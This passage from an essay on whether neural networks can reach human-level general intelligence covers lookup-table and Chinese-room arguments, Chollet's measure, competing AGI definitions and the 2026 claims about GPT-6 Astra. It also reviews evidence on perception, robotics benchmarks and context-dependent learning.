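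The reply does work against any table that someone could make. A list of 10^20 exchanges would cover one in 10^380 of the possibilities, so a judge who drew questions from a wide enough range would almost never ask one on the list. But if the judge used a published exam of 1,000 questions, a list of 1,000 answers would be enough to pass. Block's machine is impossible to build at full size, but a small version is a practical concern for anyone who tests AI systems.

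### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is often mentioned together with Block's machine, but it challenges a different claim. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to assemble good answers in Chinese symbols. To the people outside, he seems fluent. Searle argued that the man understands none of the Chinese, and that a computer running the same rules as a program wouldn't either.

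If Searle is right, running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument doesn't limit what the Chinese room can do, since it assumes the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Rohrer asked what machines can do, so a room that met the human threshold on every task would pass his test. A related argument imagines "zombies", beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) is among the sharpest critiques of behavioural definitions, but it deliberately leaves out the zombie argument, because that argument works only if intelligence requires consciousness.

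### Buying skill with practice

François Chollet's objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is more practical. He pointed out that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data, so a system's score on that task is little evidence of how it would do at anything else. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years with a small part of the game's characters, and beat the world champions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

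What ought to count, Chollet argued, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Two systems can reach the same skill at a new game after very different amounts of practice. In a simplified version of Chollet's measure, a system's score is the game's difficulty divided by the sum of its relevant prior knowledge and its practice. If the difficulty is 100 in arbitrary units and both systems start with 10 units of knowledge, one that needs 10 units of practice scores 100/20, or 5, while one that needs 10,000 scores about 0.01. Both would get the same result on a test of final skill. Chollet's exact version measures all these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so no one can compute it.

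An observer can compare both systems without examining their internals by giving them the same unfamiliar game and plotting their scores against the hours they have played. This requires a record of what each system had encountered before the test and how much it practised during the test. Rohrer's ten-game chess match already controls practice, but it doesn't account for prior knowledge.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that every score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material, and they doubt that testers can separate the two. A system may fail because it lacks an ability or because it wasn't trained on the material, and it may succeed because the test questions were in its training data. Outsiders can't correct for this afterwards, since developers neither publish the training data nor keep them fixed. This objection is strong against one-off scores on published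 tests, but much weaker against a test that is written after training has ended and measures improvement over time. Developers also have records of the training data, even when the public doesn't.

Prior knowledge is hard to measure in people, too. An adult who picks up a new video game in ten minutes has decades of experience with objects, goals and probably other games, plus whatever they inherited through evolution. Human and machine experience may therefore never be exactly comparable, but a rough comparison is still informative when the amounts of practice differ by a factor of a thousand.

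Chollet's point also fits Rohrer's standard. People can be observed learning an unfamiliar job within a few weeks, so a machine that cannot do this falls short of "everything a person can do", however good its other scores are.

### Rival definitions of AGI

Most recent definitions rely on behaviour but disagree about which behaviour. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems separately for breadth and performance. Their performance levels are "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person), "Competent" (50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th), "Virtuoso" (99th) and "Superhuman". They define AGI by capabilities rather than processes mainly because researchers know too little about the processes, and they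 left room to revise this choice if methods for studying the inside of models improve.

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of tasks from the psychology of human intelligence and divided it into ten abilities, such as reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with close to nothing for storing new long-term memories. They also warned that a system can hide a gap, as when a model with no lasting memory rereads a very long prompt each time. An outside observer can detect this sort of substitution if the test runs for longer than the prompt can cover.

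Bennett sets a more active standard, an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to explore and when to use what it knows. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. By that rule, if only a model can prove theorems and only a person can cook, neither is more adaptable than the other, which is probably right.

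Bennett also objects to rating software on its own. He writes success as *f*3(*f*2(*f*1)), where *f*1 is the software, *f*2 the hardware that runs it and *f*3 the environment, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. The same software can succeed on one piece of hardware and fail on another, so a test result measures the whole system, not just the network.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu reject the behavioural approach, mainly because a definition based on performance gives engineers no guidance on what to build. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking by similar processes. A machine could have either without the other. They want human-like intelligence, and they list five features of a system's organisation that testers could check, such as a single store of knowledge that the system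 can revise without retraining.

That is a fair complaint about a research plan, but a behavioural test for general intelligence does not need to include instructions for building it. The two authors have not built a system to their specification, so there is no evidence yet that the five features produce general ability. If a machine without those features did everything a person can, it is hard to see what practical conclusion would follow from refusing to call it generally intelligent.

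| Definition | What a tester examines | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at most of it |
| *Levels of AGI* | Breadth and performance across mostly cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |
| Bennett | Adaptation, with its costs in data and energy | A human scientist |
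| Subasioglu and Subasioglu | Internal organisation | Five architectural features |

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of intelligence could be neutral. "Intelligent" both describes behaviour and praises it, as "healthy" does, so anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour to value. OpenAI's definition favours work that people pay for. *Levels of AGI* objects to using economic value alone but leaves out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find no explanation for that choice. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a physical test in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee.

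The choice of tasks depends on values, and much of the disagreement about AGI comes from that choice. But once someone has chosen the tasks, whether a machine can do them is a matter of fact. For example, people can disagree about whether the definition should include making coffee and still agree on whether a robot has made it.

### Which human?

Rohrer's threshold, everything a person can do, could refer to one individual or to people collectively. No individual can do everything that people can do. A surgeon, for example, usually can't fly an airliner or translate Hungarian. A machine that matched some human expert at every task would be far more capable than any individual.

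Even a standard of average performance is demanding if it applies to every task. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and half of all people reach the median on each. If the scores were unrelated, the chance that one person would reach the median on all 50 would be 1 in 2^50, or about one in a thousand trillion. The true chance is much higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but very few people would probably manage it. A machine that narrowly misses the median on two of the 50 tasks may therefore have broader abilities than almost anyone who took the test.

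The result also depends on how much practice the people in the comparison have had. *Levels of AGI* compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of people literate in English. This is sensible for measuring skill, but it builds years of human practice into the standard. Beginners would be a better comparison for measuring learning. A machine can beat every beginner and lose to every professional, and both results can be valid because the comparisons measure different things.

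Tools and time also affect the comparison. A person can do more with a calculator and a search engine, as a model can with a good harness. A fair test gives both similar help, or at least reports what help each had. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, but does it faster. If a model does a day's work in a minute, whether it is ahead of a person depends on whether speed counts.

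Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he considers the human level an arbitrary point. The same article distinguishes a system's level of performance from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with language models some years ago. That is too early by Rohrer's definition, which requires both breadth and human-level performance.

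### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. His post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used for training. Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had deleted an earlier version that put the number at 300,000. Neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

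In March, Huang had already declared on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which Fortune (2026) called a very unusual metric. Fox Business reports that Nvidia's own definition instead requires top scores on professional certifications and standardised tests across many fields. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

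Brockman was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall around Astra, perhaps at the model before it or the one after. He cared whether a system could learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considered it a detail whether it kept its memories in its weights or in written notes. Rohrer would presumably have accepted that standard, though showing that a model meets it takes evidence.

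Gary Marcus had responded on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but did not accept high scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles as proof of AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how Astra worked, which left him less sure what it could and couldn't do. That is a good reason to look inside a system even under a behavioural standard, because knowing how it works helps to predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. Marcus answered Huang's post within hours, saying it offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

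A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared its results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, from Turing's game and Nilsson's employment test to Wozniak's coffee test. It notes that none of these tests is generally accepted. Astra's scores were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but the organisation that runs the test warns against reading even a perfect score as proof of AGI. The society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities.

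The society also asked what "it" refers to when people say that it has reached AGI. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several AI systems do not all belong to Astra. The same caution applies to people, since a university can do things that none of its professors can.

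Marcus had a more specific test in mind. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The ten tasks, as listed by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, are roughly these:

1. Follow a new film, with its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about the characters.
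2. Do the same for a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
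8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, which the two agreed would be strong evidence of generality. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten completely separate systems would not count. They left out physical tasks so the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

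Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four test the limits of the most capable people. A system that did all of the first six would still need two of the hardest four to win the bet, and hardly any human could do that. Forrester therefore objects that Marcus has moved the goalposts towards superintelligence, even though Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The objection is fair if failing the bet is supposed to show that a machine lacks human-level generality. It has less force against the actual agreement, because Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence.

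Marcus wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof soon cast doubt on this for the last task, although a test proposed in a later clarification would require success on every one of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges may also have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem counts as a scientific discovery.

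The bet does have one advantage over the announcements by Huang and Brockman. Marcus and Brundage fixed their criteria 20 months before Astra came out and agreed to let a panel of judges acceptable to both decide the result.

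## Can networks generalise beyond surface likeness in perception?

Rohrer argued that convolutional networks miss similarities that don't show in the raw pixels and have no good way to combine a robot's different sensors. Experiments over the next three years mostly supported his first point. Both problems have since shrunk a great deal, mainly because of changes in training data and in how networks take in their inputs.

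### One small pattern, many positions

A convolutional network detects patterns with filters, which are small grids of weights. Suppose a filter has the weights (1, −1) in its top row and (−1, 1) in its bottom row. The network applies it to a picture with four rows of five pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. The only white pixels are the first in the top row and the second in the row below, which form a short diagonal line.

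1. The program places the filter over the four pixels in the top left corner. It multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the results: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 2.
2. It adds a bias of −1 and replaces any negative result with 0. The output here is 1.
3. It moves the filter one pixel to the right. The four pixels are now 0 and 0 above 1 and 0, so the sum is −1 and the output is 0.
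4. It carries on along the row, and then along the rows below, until the filter has been in all twelve possible positions.

The outputs form a map of three rows and four columns, with a 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. If the line moves two pixels right and one down, the 1 moves by the same amount. A later layer that keeps only the largest value in the map gets 1 in both cases, so it responds to the line wherever it is. The filter needs only five numbers, while a fully connected layer with twelve outputs would need 240 weights and have to learn to detect the line separately in each place.

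| Picture | Largest sum before the bias | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| White diagonal in the corner | 2 | 1 |
| The same diagonal, moved | 2 | 1 |
| The diagonal after a quarter turn | 1 | 0 |
| Black diagonal on white | 1 | 0 |

A person sees the same line in all four pictures, but the filter misses it in the last two. A network can learn other filters for those cases, and later layers can learn to treat them alike. But it has to learn this from examples, whereas convolution makes it tolerant of shifts from the start. A change of viewpoint is even harder to handle, because a chair seen from above shares few edges with the same chair seen from the side.

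Using the same weights everywhere also assumes that a pattern means the same thing everywhere. That is reasonable for a photograph, but not for a robot whose readings are, say, a brightness of 0.8, a distance of 2.5 metres, a loudness of 60 decibels and an elbow angle of 90 degrees. A filter two numbers wide would compare brightness with distance, then distance with loudness, then loudness with angle, and no pattern could mean the same thing in all three places. Rohrer was right that such readings do not fit a meaningful grid.

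### Shifts, textures and poses

Even networks' tolerance of shifts is weaker than the theory suggests. In 2018, Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and moved a picture within a larger frame by a single pixel. This changed the network's top-ranked label up to about 30% of the time.

Shifting a picture slightly can change the label a convolutional network gives it, because most of these networks save computation by keeping only some of the positions in each map. If a row of outputs is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps every second value, starting with the first, it gets 0, 1, 0. After a shift of one pixel, the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the network gets 0, 0, 0, so the 1 is lost. Richard Zhang of Adobe showed in 2019 that blurring each map slightly before discarding values reduces the problem. With a standard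 50-layer network, the share of pictures that got the same label after two different shifts rose from about 89% to 91%, and accuracy also rose slightly.

In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. A 50-layer network chose it only 22% of the time, and otherwise chose the texture.

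This is close to what Rohrer described, but convolution was not the cause. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network of the same design, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. The network trained on ordinary photographs could classify them without preferring shape, just as Marcus's networks could copy the even numbers in his experiment without learning to copy a final 1.

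Michael Alcorn and colleagues at Auburn University tested a network on unusual poses by rotating three-dimensional models of 30 familiar objects. The network recognised the objects in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of the randomly sampled poses. It also labelled a real photograph of an overturned school bus as a snowplough. The 97% figure needs careful interpretation, because the sample included angles and distances at which people would also struggle.

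ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues at MIT released in the same year, is a better comparison. They asked people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and where to stand. Leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these 50,000 pictures than on ImageNet. Unfamiliar backgrounds, such as a bed under a hammer, account for some of the drop.

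### Pictures with captions

In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers. Each training batch contained 32,768 pairs, and CLIP compared every picture in the batch with every text, making over a billion comparisons. Training adjusted the weights to make the lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones.

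To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose list of numbers is closest to the picture's. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet's labels that was equally accurate on ImageNet.

| Test | Trained on ImageNet labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
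| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

Captions provide the kind of likeness that Rohrer thought was missing. An office chair and a beanbag look different, but people write about sitting on both. To match pictures of them with text, the network has to represent something they have in common.

Gabriel Goh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, then looked at individual units inside CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had found similar cells in the human brain, which respond to both a particular person's face and that person's written name. The link between word and thing also caused a mistake. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

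CLIP's results could mean that it generalises better, or only that its training data already included images like those in the tests, since the internet is full of sketches and cartoons. Radford and colleagues raised this concern because CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, an old set of handwritten digits on which a simple weighted sum of pixels does better. CLIP's training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits.

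Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues have tested both explanations. They first removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and retrained CLIP. Its overall performance stayed high, which suggested real generalisation. In a later study they instead removed every drawing, painting and other rendition, so the network learned only from natural photographs. This time it did much worse on renditions, and they concluded that examples in the same style had accounted for much of CLIP's apparent ability. The second test is stricter because a sketch can teach a network about sketches in general without resembling any particular test picture.

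The psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks raised a child almost without pictures until he was 19 months old. In 1962 they reported that he could then name familiar objects in line drawings, though nobody had taught him what drawings stand for. This is only one child, but the result suggests that people can recognise familiar things in sketches with very little help. A network that needs millions of sketches to perform as well has generalised less.

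Scale has also reduced the preference for texture. In 2023, a Google image network with 22 billion weights classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test, compared with 96% for people. Unusual poses remained difficult for longer. In 2024, Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that most leading networks and language models still had trouble with objects at odd angles, with the exception of Google's Gemini 1.5. People did very well, but fell to about the level of the networks when the picture disappeared after a fraction of a second. People seem to need extra processing time to recognise an upside-down chair, which a single pass through a network doesn't allow for.

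### Mixed senses in one network

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google used a simpler solution to the grid problem. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave the squares to a transformer, the design behind language models. A picture 224 pixels on each side gives 196 squares, each with 768 numbers for its red, green and blue values. The network uses the same weights to turn every square into a token, a list of numbers of a standard length, and adds a second list that records the square's position.

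Attention then combines tokens according to their contents, so adjacent tokens in the list need not be related. This design lacks some of the assumptions about pictures that are built into convolution, so the model was less accurate than a good convolutional network when trained on ImageNet alone. It was more accurate when trained on 300 million pictures.

A token can also stand for a sound, a word or the position of a joint. In 2022, Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind used this to train Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks. They divided the range of each joint reading into 1,024 steps and used the step's number as a token. With the same weights, Gato captioned pictures, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 of the tasks, it scored at least half as well as the expert systems or people it had learned from.

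Gato shows that one network can accept all these inputs, which answers the narrow form of Rohrer's objection. It doesn't show that what the network learns from one sense helps it with another. RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, provides stronger evidence of such transfer. It learned from web pictures and text as well as from recordings of robots. In situations that the robot data did not cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. In one test it moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, whose name presumably did not appear in the robot data.

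Progress on touch has been slower because the internet holds almost no recordings of it. In 2025, Joshua Jones and colleagues at Berkeley added readings from touch sensors and a microphone to a robot model trained mainly on camera images, using language to link them. Its success rates were more than 20% higher than those of the alternatives they tried on tasks such as reaching into a bag, where the camera cannot see.

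### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Until recently, tests of simple perception showed a large gap between networks and people. On BLINK, a 2024 set of questions about things people take in at a glance, such as which of two points is nearer, people scored 95.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 51.3%, when guessing would have scored about 38%. On BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles from January 2026 that needs very little language, adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%.

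Google DeepMind published a different sort of test on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 elementary prompts, which come in 136 families of four. One task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the prompts combine text with a picture and the rest are text only.

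Each family of questions in the exam has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. This makes the exam a fairly direct test of generalisation beyond the surface. To get credit for a family under the main measure, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts. It cannot use code or web search.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of the 18 models. It was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

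If Astra's 2.2% chance of error applied equally to every answer, its chance of giving sixteen right answers in a row would be 0.978^16, or about 70%. Astra did much better than that, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of question families, with nearly all its answers in the other families correct.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all the models' wrong answers to visual perception, though only 58% of the prompts include pictures. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests that the models often lose necessary detail when they process the picture, and that reasoning for longer doesn't restore it.

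It is less clear than the exam's name implies that this counts as falling short of people. Faisal reports that four people checked each starting question and that the exam kept only those that at least three of them got right. Their average on one attempt was 90.8%, below Astra's 97.8%. If that average covers the kept questions, more than a third of those questions had one wrong answer among the four people. The 92.4% figure is for sixteen answers in a row, so it has to be compared with people who faced the same rule, and some of them would surely slip on a tedious counting question somewhere in the series.

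The choice of questions also affects both scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary sights. It also leaves out questions that several people got wrong, which raises the human score. On these figures, the best model is right about as often as a person but makes some errors that few people would.

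### Robots

Robots are the fairest test of Rohrer's complaint, since he had them in mind. Google DeepMind released a new model for robots on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements.

The best-known result for Gemini Robotics 2.5 comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), says that a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed and put them into sorted containers. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the system succeeded 96% of the time. Google has not said how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the 96%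 applies to single parts, a robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time.

In the laboratory, Google tried the model on over 200 tasks, and another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives some of the scores. Success rates rose from 0% with the previous model to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking a cup off a hook and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains in one generation, but nearly half of the sweeping attempts still failed.

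General-purpose language models can also control robots surprisingly well. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams thought the fifth version was astonishingly good.

The most informative test for Rohrer's purposes is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. After five practice runs at each task, the model attempted it in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scenes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

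Astra was perfect on three of the ten tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. All the models could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts between them, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

Astra's failures came in tasks with cloth and dishes, where a robot has to grasp something awkward and release it in the right place. The new rooms and lighting do not seem to have been the main difficulty, since every task had them, including those Astra did perfectly. Trouble recognising familiar things when they look different would therefore explain little of this pattern.

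新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated contest, which does show some weaknesses in perception. Four language models beat programs built specially for robots at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one such program, Paimon, at tasks like opening doors and pouring. Noise or an obstruction in the camera picture lowered every model's score. In one task, a model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily, and lifted it properly only after a hint to use the handles.

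Perceiving an object, such as the pot, involves more than knowing what to call it. A person who has never seen a particular pot still sees where to hold it. This is a likeness between objects that look different, like the one between the office chair and the beanbag, and here the model needed to be told about it.

The same contest provides some evidence on combining different senses. When the testers removed feedback on how far the robot's movements had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Removing the depth readings also lowered success to 80%. So the models used several kinds of readings that share no grid, although the harness did much of the conversion into a usable form.

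### The ten-year-old and the cat

In July 2026, Yann LeCun said that no robot matches a ten-year-old or a cat. He has long used the example of a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without special training. LeCun helped invent convolutional networks in the 1980s. He later left Meta to found a company that works on models of the physical world, so he has a stake in alternatives to language models.

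The tests of November 2026 strongly support him on that example. Real robots do no better on hard tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, while a ten-year-old would do it faster and for less money.

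The robots' bodies don't fully explain their failures either. In 2024, researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, an inexpensive two-armed robot with grippers simpler than a humanoid's hands. Those grippers were good enough to do laundry and load a dishwasher when a person watched and steered the robot by hand.

The best reply to LeCun is that the gap is closing quickly, through systems he considers a dead end. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in 143 attempts.

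In Playground's index, the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed older model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the recent pace lasts another year, the company expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes each. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter of them.

Those forecasts differ widely, and the faster one depends heavily on two models released eight days apart. Playground suspects that the laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots, because the two newest leaders are better at robot control than their coding ability would predict. If so, part of the gain may come from practice on similar tasks, which was Chollet's objection to judging intelligence by scores. A household chore that nobody had trained the models for would be a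 better test than another point on the curve.

A child is a more useful comparison than a cat. A cat cannot add on an abacus or read a neon sign, but it can run along a fence and land on a moving branch, which no current robot can do, so neither the cat nor the robot is ahead overall. A child can do most of what both can do, though not run along a fence like a cat. LeCun's remark is therefore a fair description of robots in 2026, but it covers hands, balance and speed as well as sight, and scores for perception alone are much closer to human scores.

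## Can a network change its behaviour with the context?

A driver who recognises everything on a road still has to know which side to drive on. Rohrer complained that "existing approaches map one set of inputs to one action", which would leave a network unable to treat the same scene differently in America and Britain. Whether this is a real limit depends on whether the inputs can include context, such as the country, as well as the scene.

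### One road, two answers

Suppose a car meets an oncoming van on a narrow road with no markings. Let +1 mean steering right and −1 mean steering left. The safe move is +1 in the United States and −1 in the United Kingdom. The network gets only the camera image, which happens to be identical in both countries, and half of its training examples come from each. If training minimises the squared error, the average error for an output *y* is

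½(*y* − 1)² + ½(*y* + 1)² = *y*² + 1

The average error is smallest when *y* is 0, so the network learns to drive straight at the van. Always steering right would be safe half the time, but its average error is 2, compared with 1 for going straight. If nine-tenths of the examples were American, the output would be 0.8 in both countries. A network that gives a probability for each action doesn't average left and right into going straight, but it gives each a probability of 50%, so the choice between them is random.

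If we add an input *c*, which is 0 in the United States and 1 in the United Kingdom, the formula *y* = 1 − 2*c* gives the safe move in both countries with only one weight and a bias. Some decisions, such as whether to wait for oncoming cars before turning, need a slightly larger network. A left turn crosses the oncoming traffic only in America, and a right turn crosses it only in Britain, so the decision is an "exclusive or" of the turn and the country, which needs two hidden units.

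The larger network still maps each set of inputs to one action, since the country is now one of the inputs. The same is true of a person, who acts partly on her knowledge that she is in Britain. So what Rohrer describes limits a network that receives only the current camera image, and giving the network the context removes that limitation. The remaining practical question is whether someone can tell the system its context or the system can infer it. The evidence for the context, such as the last road sign, may be several minutes old, so the system also needs some kind of memory. The recurrent networks that Smith defended at the workshop had such a memory.

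### Learning one country and losing another

The order of training can undo this. Suppose the same small network, *y* = *b* + *wc*, starts with *b* and *w* at 0 and trains first on American examples only. Because *c* is always 0, *w* has no effect and never changes, and *b* rises to 1. The network then trains on British examples only. Because *c* is always 1, every adjustment changes *b* and *w* by the same amount. Their sum has to fall from 1 to −1, so each falls by 1, leaving *b* at 0 and *w* at −1. The network now drives correctly in Britain, but in America it outputs 0 and drives straight at the van.

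Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training on one country at a time overwrites a weight needed for the other. The values *b* = 1 and *w* = −2 work in both countries, and training on a mixture of examples would find them.

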